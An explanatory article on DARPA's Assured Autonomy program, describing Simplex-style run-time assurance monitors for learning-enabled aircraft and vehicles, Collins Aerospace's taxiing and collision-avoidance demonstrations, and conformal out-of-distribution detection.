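# DARPA's Assured Autonomy Program and Runtime Monitors for Learning-Enabled Military Systems

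## What the program set out to do and how runtime monitors work

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Defense Department that funds high-risk technology. Starting in 2018, it paid universities and companies to find ways to show that aircraft, ground vehicles and submersibles with neural networks are safe, both before they are used and while they operate. Much of the work went into runtime monitors, which are software that checks a system while it operates and raises a signal when a stated condition fails or comes into doubt. On some vehicles the signal is only a warning, while on others it triggers a switch from the neural network to a simpler, better-understood controller. Air Force and Navy researchers worked on related designs.

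### Why a neural network defeats ordinary certification

In certification, an authority checks a system against the standards for its class. The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), DO-178's central principle is tracing, which means that every line of code must be linked to a requirement and every requirement to code.

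A neural network's code is a short generic routine that multiplies and adds, and nearly the same routine could recognise runways or cats. What the network does depends on its weights, the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. No engineer chose any of these numbers to satisfy a particular requirement. DO-178 also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, but one photograph can exercise nearly every line of a network's code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next. Collins Aerospace, one of the program's contractors, wrote in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) that nothing in the source code traces to design intent, and that engineers can't rely on structural coverage or, yet, on formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that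 software meets its specification.

That leaves testing, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels can take 256^10,000 different values, a number with about 24,000 digits. The alternative is to judge the vehicle as one would a human driver, by its accident record over a long period. Announcing the program, DARPA (2017) argued that this approach alone would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials but, in DARPA's view, gives very little confidence about rare events with grave consequences. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for would-be contractors, Sandeep Neema (2017), the DARPA program manager who launched the effort, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that testing driverless cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Testing aircraft this way is no easier.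 *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

Neema illustrated the gap with a car's brakes. In a manual brake-by-wire system, electronics carry the driver's command to the brakes, and engineers know how to assure that such a system is safe. The established methods no longer assure safety when the car brakes by itself to avoid collisions, using a camera, a trained network that interprets the picture, and a controller that learns how the car responds.

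DARPA's web page on the program, *Assured Autonomy*, defined a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour comes from "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a learning process. Such a component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. A computer-controlled machine with at least one such part is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system. DARPA deliberately kept the definition broad enough to cover image classifiers, control policies learned by trial and error, and learned models of how a vehicle moves.

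### The Simplex arrangement, on a car approaching a wall

Engineers already had a way of living with controllers they did not trust. It goes by the name of Simplex, and its slogan, which *S3A* (2012) repeats, is "using simplicity to control complexity". Its inventors wanted to try out new and complicated controllers on safety-critical machines without risking the machine, and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Early uses included remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. The literature has a confusing number of names for the parts, but there are four of them, and a car driving itself toward a wall is enough to show what each one does:

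- The untrusted controller is a neural network that sets the throttle and the brake. It drives well, as far as anyone can tell.
- The backup controller does one thing, which is to brake as hard as possible.
- The monitor reads the car's speed and its distance from the wall many times a second, and computes whether the car could still stop.
- The switch passes the network's command to the wheels while the answer is yes, and the backup controller's command once the answer is no.

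The monitor checks whether the car can still stop before it reaches the wall. Under full braking, a car with speed v and deceleration b travels v²/2b before it stops, so it can stop in time if its distance from the wall, d, satisfies d ≥ v²/2b. Hobbs and colleagues, who use the same example, call a state allowed if the car has not hit the wall, and safe if the car will never hit it, given what its brakes can do. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state but not a safe one. It would need about 125 metres to stop if b is 8 metres per second squared, a fair figure for dry tarmac. A monitor that checked only for allowed states would not raise its signal until the car hit the wall.

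The monitor runs at intervals, so it also has to allow for what the network might do before the next check. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second and the car can accelerate at no more than 3 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to brake to a stop. If the network applies full throttle for one interval, the car moves about 2 metres closer to the wall and reaches 20.3 metres per second, which increases its braking distance to 25.8 metres. The switch therefore has to trip when the car is about 27.8 metres from the wall.

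With that margin in place, the guarantee follows by induction. The car starts in a safe state. Whenever the monitor lets the network drive for an interval, the car is still in a safe state at the end, because the monitor has already allowed for the worst command the network could give. Whenever the backup controller brakes instead, the car stays in a safe state, because a safe state is defined as one from which full braking works. Hobbs and colleagues write the general condition as x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀, where x is the vehicle's state and C_S is the set of safe states. A set with this property is called forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves.

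The proof does not depend on anything inside the neural network, so it still holds if an engineer retrains or replaces the network. That is most of its appeal, and it is why Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance (their general term for architectures in which a monitor can override an untrusted controller) as a near-term path to certification. They caution that run-time assurance is meant to raise confidence in a system, and that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

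In the classic design, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it, engineers must certify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) offers a variant with a proof of safety that holds even when the backup controller is unverified and possibly wrong.

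The backup controller only has to keep or restore safety and doesn't have to do the network's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats this difference as central to the design. A car's backup can usually just stop the car, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to perform a manoeuvre. In the best-known case, the untrusted controller was a human. Hobbs and colleagues recount how, in May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun fitting in the fall of 2014, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

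### Where the arrangement gets hard

A single formula is enough for the wall, but not for most vehicles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching logic as the key challenge in any Simplex design. The vehicle crashes if the switch happens too late, but if it happens too early, the backup controller does most of the driving and the neural network adds little. Designers have derived switching rules from control theory or from reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach from its current one. Each rule is specific to the machine, so designers have to derive a new one for each new vehicle.

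The set of safe states also depends on the backup controller. Weaker brakes shrink it, and a backup that could steer as well as brake might enlarge it. The largest set that any controller could achieve, given the limits of the machine, is called the viability kernel. When designers can't write the safe set as a formula, they can define it implicitly through a known backup action, such as slamming on the brakes. Other designs replace the all-or-nothing switch with a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible. With a filter, the car in the example might brake gently a little earlier and never need the full stop.

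All of this reasoning relies on a model of the vehicle. If the road is wet and b is 4 instead of 8, the braking distance doubles and the proof no longer applies to the real car. Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model and plan for the worst case, which reduces performance.

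Vehicles with learned perception pose a further problem, which partly explains why the program needed more than Simplex. The monitor needs an accurate distance to the wall. If a neural network estimates that distance from a camera image, the network's errors carry over into the monitor. If the network wrongly puts the wall 200 metres away, the monitor will approve a command that hits it, even if the switching logic has been verified. The designer needs either an independent sensor that does not rely on learning or a different kind of monitor, one that checks whether the network can be trusted on that particular image.

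### Conditional evidence and the four technical areas

Neema's briefing of 15 August 2017 connects these monitors to an older method, the assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. In an ordinary assurance case, a proof or a test result simply counts as evidence, marked E. For learning-enabled systems, Neema introduced "conditional evidence", marked E′.

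Conditional evidence is a result that supports a safety claim only while some assumption holds. An analysis might show that the car always stops before the wall if its distance estimate is off by less than a metre, or if the camera images resemble the ones the network trained on. Engineers can't guarantee at design time that the assumption will hold on every future drive, so a monitor checks it during operation. If the assumption fails, the part of the safety argument that depended on it is no longer supported, and the vehicle should respond. DARPA called the overall scheme continual assurance, meaning that engineers provide assurance provisionally at design time and the system then monitors, updates and evaluates it during operation.

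The program divided the work into four technical areas:

- Design for assurance covered tools for building and verifying learning-enabled systems before use, through formal proof and through simulations that try to provoke unexpected behaviour. These teams were to supply the conditional evidence, and ideally to generate the matching monitors automatically.
- Assurance monitoring and control covered the monitors. Neema wanted some to enforce hard safety limits, some to enforce constraints on the system's architecture, and others to detect when the data a vehicle meets has shifted away from its training data. Learning algorithms that respect safety constraints belonged here too.
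- Dynamic assurance covered assurance cases in a form that a computer can re-evaluate while the vehicle operates.
- Integration and experimentation platforms covered the vehicles and simulators on which everyone else had to try out their tools.

Whoever won a contract to run a platform could not also win one to build the tools, even as a subcontractor. This separated the people who set the test problems from the people who tried to solve them, although the two groups worked closely together, as DARPA wanted.

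### Schedule and targets

The plan covered 48 months, from May 2018 to April 2022, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. The first phase was for initial research and tools, the second for enhancement, and the third for maturing the technology and demonstrating it on the platforms, according to *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2017). Neema gave figures for each phase.

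| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (15 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring overhead, as a share of system resources | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in a dynamic assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of the baseline | 0.01 | 0.001 |
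| Size of system that design-time tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learning-enabled components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 components |

Overhead is the extra load that monitoring puts on the vehicle's resources, relative to what the system normally uses. Dimensions are the variables needed to describe the system's state; the car-and-wall example has two. The most ambitious target is a thousandfold cut in physical trials, from 10,000–100,000 to 10–100, few enough for a test range to run. Monitors and proofs would then have to provide the assurance that the omitted trials would have given.

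These figures deserve limited weight because Neema labelled them as illustrations and told bidders to propose metrics specific to their own approaches. Letting bidders choose their metrics was probably sensible in a field with no agreed measures, but it means that two teams could each meet their targets without anyone being able to compare their results.

The same briefing used a hypothetical autonomous surface ship to show how the difficulty might increase. In phase 1, the ship would learn to recognise other vessels, and the assurance case would cover the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In phase 2, it would learn to pursue a vessel trying to evade it. In phase 3, it would learn how both ships move, and the work would move from simulation to a physical stand-in for the first time. In practice, some teams used hardware sooner, with live tests on an aircraft and a ground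 vehicle in phase 1.

### Money and contracts

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (March 2019) lists $15.7 million for the program in fiscal 2018, $17.52 million in fiscal 2019, and a request for $25.55 million in fiscal 2020, for a total of just under $59 million. DARPA attributed the 2020 increase to faster development and to testing on several platforms. Its plans for that year included monitors to detect shifts away from the training data. For 2021 onward, the document projects spending only for the much larger artificial-intelligence project that contained Assured Autonomy, so it doesn't give the program's full cost.

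The Air Force Research Laboratory's office in Rome, New York, handled the contracts and received 34 offers. AFCEA's *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems* reported awards of $7.78 million to Rockwell Collins (later part of Collins Aerospace) and $7.20 million to Vanderbilt University. HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California, received $9.96 million for work on monitoring, assurance cases and design-time evidence.

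At least two of these contracts grew in value and were extended. Vanderbilt's rose to $9.92 million and its end date moved from April 2022 to August 2024, according to HigherGov's contract listing *FA875018C0089*. HRL's potential value rose to $12.61 million and its end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*. The program's published schedule ended in 2022, but some of its contracts stayed open for two years after that. Neema was no longer in charge by May 2022, when DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational test office, listed William Martin as project lead.

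### Platforms and teams

Neema had anticipated two platforms, but by the end of phase 1 there were three, one each for air, land and undersea. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) named the organisations below as those behind that phase's main demonstrations. *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (2021), a talk by Scherlis, the director of the DARPA office in charge, identified the undersea vehicle.

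| Domain | Who ran the platform | Vehicle or simulator | Research teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Boeing | Small test aircraft; simulator using the X-Plane flight software | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT Inc. |
| Undersea | Northrop Grumman | Iver3 unmanned submersible | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania |
| Land | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | Polaris MRZR light military vehicle | HRL Laboratories |

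More people took part than the table shows. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, according to the program's Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, and one of the team's aims was to generate runtime monitors for learning-enabled components automatically. A group at Imperial College London also announced a grant from the program (SAIL (2018)). Boeing offered the teams ground-based software testbeds and, as Neema told Inside Defense in an early interview, a modified Cessna.

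## Switching to a backup controller on Boeing's test aircraft

Boeing's main task for the air teams was to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway with nobody steering. Boeing's experimental system, TaxiNet, has a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the cross-track error (how many metres the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (how many degrees its nose points away from the centreline's direction). A hand-coded controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

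Published versions of the network vary in size. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, which takes in a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. The version in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers. The controller is tiny by comparison. In *SAVER* (2024), which covers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, it is a single formula:

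φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the cross-track error in metres, θ is the heading error in degrees and φ is the steering angle. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it. The formula gives −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1, or about 8 degrees of steering back toward the line. An engineer can check this arithmetic by hand but has no comparable way to check that the picture really showed 5 metres and 10 degrees.

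TaxiNet's failures came from how it interpreted camera images. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), researchers from the University of California and Boeing used VerifAI, a testing toolkit from Berkeley, to simulate more than 4,000 taxis of 30 seconds each, varying the weather, time of day and starting position. Because some runs began as much as 8 metres off the line, they relaxed the requirement to give the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there. The aircraft met this requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

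The failures had recognisable causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It was erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, but this stopped when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. It also veered off about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crossed and hid the painted markings. When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, the failed runs all succeeded. Retraining on more varied images reduced the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6%, or about one in 170, in the best version, although the crossing still caused trouble. The researchers chose awkward starting positions, so ordinary taxiing would go better, but the figure is still far above aviation's standard of one failure in a billion flight hours.

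### The Collins monitors and what each one computes

Collins Aerospace expected that a network like this would always have some unexpected behavior, so it put monitors around it. Darren Cofer, who led the company's team, sorted the possible monitors by what they examine. A monitor can check the inputs for conditions in which the network is known to perform badly. It can check the pattern of activity inside the network, or whether the outputs break some bound or contradict each other. It can also check only the aircraft, for instance whether it is still on the runway.

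The taxiing demonstration relied mostly on checking the aircraft. Collins Aerospace built three monitors that estimate the cross-track error by conventional means, plus one that checks the network's input:

- The GPS monitor integrates the velocity reported by the satellite receiver. Collins treated this as the best estimate whenever it was available.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline in the camera image by detecting edges and patterns, with no learning involved. It takes over when GPS is missing or has the larger error, and its estimate also resets the GPS position.
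- The inertial monitor integrates the aircraft's measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate that the GPS or vision monitor last supplied. It is for use when both of those are out.
- The confidence monitor, a novelty detector, tests whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. Its job is to let the aircraft resume after a temporary slowdown or stop.

The order of preference makes sense given how errors grow. Suppose the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 metres per second sideways. The position would be wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 3 metres after a minute. An accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared would also produce an error of half a metre after 10 seconds, but 18 metres after a minute, because the monitor integrates acceleration twice to get position. The inertial monitor is therefore useful only for short gaps. The GPS estimate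 also drifts, though more slowly, so it needs the resets.

The monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence and passes it to the contingency manager. The contingency manager uses this estimate, the aircraft's braking profiles and a runway database to issue one of three commands, NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Under NORMAL, the network's estimates steer the aircraft and the monitors do not intervene. Either the aircraft's current position or the point where it would stop can trigger SLOW or HALT.

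The backup controller here does little more than apply the brakes. Taxiing is about the easiest aviation problem for this architecture because an aircraft on the ground can stop. But an aircraft standing on a runway is in the way of others, so Collins listed avoiding unnecessary stops among the safety requirements, along with staying on the runway. It also kept several monitors, partly so that losing one sensor would not force a stop.

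### How early the monitor has to act

Suppose an aircraft taxis at 8 metres per second, the monitor and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the brakes then slow the aircraft at 2 metres per second squared. These numbers are illustrative, not Boeing's. The aircraft covers 8 × 0.5 = 4 metres before the brakes act and 8²/(2 × 2) = 16 metres while braking, so it needs 20 metres to stop.

Whether the aircraft stays on the runway depends on how much of that distance is sideways. If it points 10 degrees away from the centreline and brakes in a straight line, it stops about 3.5 metres further from the centreline. The contingency manager has to add those 3.5 metres, plus any error the selected monitor might have, to the current cross-track error and command HALT while the total would still leave the aircraft on the runway.

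The same arithmetic explains the SLOW command. At 4 metres per second the stopping distance is 2 + 4 = 6 metres, and the sideways movement at 10 degrees is about 1 metre. Halving the speed reduces the stopping distance by 70%. According to Collins, it also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so many incidents never need to end in a halt. Waiting for confirmation to avoid false alarms increases the stopping distance. If the monitor waited one more second, the aircraft at 8 metres per second would need 28 metres instead of 20.

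Many published switching rules get this timing wrong, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. A popular rule predicts the vehicle's path under the untrusted controller over a fixed period and switches to the backup if that path reaches an unsafe state. With a period of one second, the taxiing aircraft's monitor would predict only 8 metres ahead, and by the time it detected a problem, the aircraft would need 12 metres more than it had to stop. The sound rule is to switch when the vehicle is about to leave the safe set, though Miller and colleagues show that this can take control away from the untrusted controller when leaving it in charge would have been safe. Collins's monitor follows the sound rule by testing the aircraft's predicted stopping point rather than its present position alone.

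### Contracts, an assurance case and generated code

The architecture relies on the selector, the contingency manager and the monitors rather than trusting the network, so Collins applied its formal methods to those components. Its engineers described the architecture in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a notation for components and the connections between them, and wrote contracts for components. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. The AGREE tool checks that the contracts are compatible.

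In a made-up example, the selector's contract guarantees that its estimate is within 1 metre of the truth, assuming that at least one monitor correctly reports its own error. The contingency manager's contract assumes that accuracy and guarantees a HALT command before the predicted stopping point comes within 1 metre of the runway's edge. If the brakes work as described, the two contracts together imply that the aircraft stays on the runway. Neither contract refers to the network. But AGREE can't establish that a monitor reports its error correctly, so that assumption has to be justified by other means.

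Resolute, another tool, builds the assurance case from the same AADL model. In its case, Collins argued that the system had a run-time assurance architecture, that it had diverse monitors and a sound method for choosing among them, that the selector and contingency manager were correct, and that the system's responses minimised stops when a monitor was available. To support the correctness claim, Collins synthesised the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications rather than writing them by hand, and produced proofs that they met those specifications.

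### What the ASTM standard requires

Collins based the design on ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 industry standard for bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". This is the standard's term for any part that engineers can't assure by the usual methods, such as a neural network or a purchased autopilot whose source code is unavailable. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the standard and its second edition, which was then being voted on. Their group includes people from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing.

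The revised standard surrounds the complex function with the monitor and switch of a Simplex design and one or more backups, which it calls recovery functions. It adds an input manager, which checks incoming data for validity and consistency before the other components use it. All of these surrounding components must meet the assurance level required for the complex function's job. If a steering mistake could be catastrophic, the monitor and the recovery function must meet the most demanding level, even though the network meets none.

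The most demanding requirement is that the designer list every condition in which the complex function is supposed to operate and provide, for each one, a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. If either is missing, the designer must build it or prohibit operation in that condition. For TaxiNet, an obvious gap would be a dark runway without GPS. The vision monitor might find no line, and the inertial estimate would become useless within a minute or so, so the rule would forbid taxiing based on the network's output.

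The designer must also set the monitor's trigger threshold so that the recovery function still has room to work, as in the 20-metre calculation, and must account for delays. Control may return to the complex function afterwards, provided the system doesn't switch rapidly between the two. With several monitors, the switch must receive a single unambiguous choice, which Collins's selector provides, and the designer must state the order of priority.

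As is usual with Simplex, the benefit of this work is freedom to change the network. Nagarajan and colleagues write that one aim of the revision is to let a manufacturer upgrade the complex function after certification while changing the certification as little as possible. The standard leaves the hard engineering to the applicant and gives no guidance on how to build a monitor for a camera-based network. The drafting group was also still debating whether the complex function's raw, unassured output should pass through the input manager before it reaches the monitor and the switch.

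### The simulated defect and the live taxi exercise

Collins Aerospace tested the architecture on Boeing's taxiing platform, Deep Taxi, using versions of the network deliberately trained on limited data. One version was trained only on morning images and then had to taxi at 4 p.m., while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. Both behaved unsafely at some points. With the monitors connected, the system commanded SLOW or HALT when the predicted cross-track error required it, and kept the aircraft safe. The company published videos of individual runs and also described the demonstration in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020).

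The defect was realistic, since time of day had caused TaxiNet to make errors in the tests by Fremont and colleagues. It was also easy for the position monitors to handle, because a GPS estimate doesn't depend on the time of day. The runs show that the mechanism worked from end to end, but not how often it would miss a failure or stop for no reason. Measuring that would take thousands of runs over varied conditions, including some with the GPS degraded.

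Phase 1 ended with a live exercise on a small test aircraft, which DARPA reported in January 2020. During taxi, the system detected an obstacle in the aircraft's path, and a safety method steered the aircraft around it. When the testers obscured the camera feed or added noise to it, the system detected the interference and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

DARPA attributed part of this to an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, a method that detects an anomalous input, such as an obstacle in the aircraft's path, and then works out a safe response. Stopping needs only working brakes and a clear space ahead, whereas going around an obstacle needs a good estimate of where the obstacle is and where the pavement ends, so more of the system has to work correctly. DARPA's announcement does not include the number of runs, the detection distances or the number of false alarms. Neema said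 at the time that important work remained before the technology would be eligible for real-world use. The published evidence shows that the monitors could run on a moving aircraft and trigger the right response at least once in each situation.

### Collision avoidance in flight

Phase 2 dealt with aircraft in flight, where stopping was no longer an option. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network that Boeing trained to steer an aircraft around another one and back to its route. The network learned by trial and error in a simplified two-dimensional simulation, over roughly a million encounters, or three years of simulated flying. Its inputs are eight numbers, including each aircraft's speed and heading and the distance between them. To plan the next 400 seconds, the software runs the network and the simulation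 forward together and produces 20 waypoints at 20-second intervals. This takes less than 60 milliseconds.

In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the system avoided the conflict and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the other aircraft was already too close at the start. The simulation favored the system in some ways, as the other aircraft never changed course and the system knew its position perfectly. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the system failed too often to work alone and needed an assurance monitor. They demonstrated the system on a Cessna 208 at Grant County in 2021.

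*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the run-time assurance for this system. When an alert comes in, the neural network and a conventional backup planner each generate a route. The assurance software predicts both aircraft's paths under each route and assesses whether the aircraft would stay "well clear" of each other. A selector then chooses one of the routes, and the autopilot flies it. Because the network plans several minutes of waypoints at a time, the software can reject a bad plan before the aircraft begins to fly it, whereas the taxiing monitors had to catch a steering error while it was happening. The demonstrations covered various encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and a network that the team had deliberately made defective.

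Cofer's team reported the flight test at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in 2022. In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a talk from about the same time, he said that run-time assurance had guaranteed the absence of unintended behaviours in the collision-avoidance system. Unintended behaviour is a technical concern in aviation, and Cofer had also written a 2021 conference paper about it. He argues that in ordinary software it comes from something an inspector can identify, such as a stray line of code or an unneeded element of a model, but in a trained network it can come from the data. An input unlike anything in training may activate the network in a new way and produce a dangerous output, even if no line of code is faulty.

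After the flights, the team found such behaviour in the network using Marabou, a program that can prove a statement about a network's output over a whole range of inputs or find a counterexample. Cofer reports that the network always turns away when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. Its output differed from what the analysts expected in five of the six standard encounters they tried, and at one test point a small change in the input flipped the command from a hard left turn to a right turn. The probable reason is that training encounters rarely reached the edge of the permitted distance.

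The flight demonstration had succeeded despite the network's unintended behaviours, which shows how little a few successful flights reveal about a network. This also supports the case for the monitor. The assurance software predicts separation directly, so it should reject a plan that flies too close to another aircraft even if nobody knew the network might produce one. "Guarantee" still needs a narrow reading. The unintended behaviours remained in the network, and the architecture was meant to keep them from causing a loss of separation, provided the other aircraft flew roughly as predicted and the backup planner had a better plan. The monitor would accept a plan that wasted fuel or strayed into closed airspace unless someone had given it a rule about that.

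### When the monitor shares the network's sensors

All of this assumes that the monitor can be right when the network is wrong. Two of Collins's three position monitors need no camera, but a vision error could still reach them, because the vision monitor's estimate resets the GPS position and the inertial monitor starts from whichever estimate was best. If the vision monitor mistook some other painted line for the centreline, the reset could copy the error into the GPS estimate and then the inertial one. All three monitors would then agree on a wrong position. This could plausibly happen at the runway crossing where TaxiNet failed, since the markings disappear there for conventional software as well. Selecting an estimate by confidence helps only if the vision monitor's confidence drops when it makes the mistake.

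The collision-avoidance system has even less diversity. The network, the backup planner and the assurance software all get their information about the other aircraft from ADS-B, the signal in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. The monitor protects against bad planning, as intended, but if the broadcast is wrong or the other aircraft has no transmitter, it will approve a collision course.

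Sometimes there is no second sensor, and the designer has to check the first using its own data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) borrows a technique from satellite navigation, where a receiver with more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree. A network locates several features of the runway in the camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each position. The monitor then tests whether those points are consistent with the runway's known shape. One badly misplaced corner will stand out. The check should catch scattered errors like this much better than systematic ones, because if the network shifted all the points together, they could still fit the runway's shape as seen from a slightly different place.

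Cofer also questioned his own architecture, asking on a 2020 slide whether engineers can really define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing, it seems they can, at least while GPS works. The network has to hold the aircraft within 1.5 metres of a line, but the monitor only has to detect whether the aircraft is about to leave a much wider strip of pavement, so a cruder estimate will do. Collision avoidance also looks fairly encouraging, because predicting two paths and measuring the gap between them is simpler than planning a good route. The answer is much less clear for tasks such as recognising an unexpected object on the runway, where a monitor good enough to catch the network's mistakes might need to be another network.

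### Who verifies the monitor

A backup controller can be used without proof that it is always safe if its commands are checked first. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* tests this approach on groups of simulated F-16s that fly at one another across a circle. The backup is derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and nobody has proved that it always prevents collisions. It must therefore submit a complete sequence of commands, which is accepted only if a model of the aircraft shows that it is permanently safe. Safety still depends on the checking software and the aircraft model being correct.

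Verifying the monitor and the switch has since become a research topic itself. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA's Langley Research Center applied formal methods to the Simplex monitor and switch for drones, in operations such as following a leader and returning to a safe place. Collins's synthesis of its selector and contingency manager is part of the same effort. However, a proof about a specification does not guarantee that the running software is correct, because the computer runs compiled code, and translating the specification into that code can introduce errors.

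*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses that translation for Copilot, a language in which NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes a condition over streams of sensor data, for example that the average of the last five temperature readings is below 18 degrees, and Copilot generates C code that calls a handler whenever the condition holds. The team's new tool, CopilotVerifier, runs alongside the compiler. For each monitor, it tries to prove that the C program, given the same inputs, will call the same handlers with the same values at every step as the original description, and will crash only where the original would.

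CopilotVerifier quickly exposed several bugs in the compiler when run on Copilot's own test examples, including unsafe use of memory and C code that did not match the description. In one case, the generated code computed the sign of zero as 1, where Copilot's definition gives 0. A monitor that used that function to tell left from right could have misbehaved when the aircraft was exactly on the centreline. The developers have fixed all of these bugs. The project took just under a year, while teams have spent many years verifying entire compilers. It took less time because CopilotVerifier proves each generated program correct rather than the compiler itself.

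Scott and colleagues distinguish this job, verification, from validation, which means establishing whether the monitor checks the right thing. For the taxiing aircraft, a tool like theirs could prove that the compiled monitor commands HALT whenever the predicted stopping point crosses the limit, but it could not detect whether the engineers had calculated that limit from the wrong runway width.

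## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Most of the Collins monitors relied on an independent measurement of the aircraft's position. Where a camera is the only sensor, a monitor can still check whether each picture resembles the network's training images. Networks tend to be accurate on inputs similar to their training data, but they can be badly wrong on dissimilar ones, called out-of-distribution inputs, without any sign of the error in the output.

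Xenofon Koutsoukos's team at Vanderbilt University built this check for the program using inductive conformal anomaly detection, a method older than Assured Autonomy. The team made the method work on camera images and run fast enough for a moving vehicle.

### From a picture to a p-value

The method compares the strangeness of a new picture with the strangeness of pictures known to be ordinary. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the procedure. Engineers carry out the first three steps before the vehicle operates, and the software repeats the fourth for every new input:

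1. Split the l training examples, z₁ to z_l, into a proper training set (z₁ to z_m) and a calibration set (the remaining l − m examples).
2. Train a compact model on the proper training set. The model has to supply a nonconformity score, α, which is a number saying how unusual an input is compared with that set.
3. Compute the score α_i of every calibration example and store the scores in order.
4. Compute the new input's score, α′, and find the share of calibration scores that are at least as large. This share is the p-value:

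p = |{i : α_i ≥ α′}| / (l − m)

The vertical bars mean "the number of". The calibration set has to be separate from the training pictures because a model usually handles those better than new ones, so ordinary new pictures would look strange by comparison.

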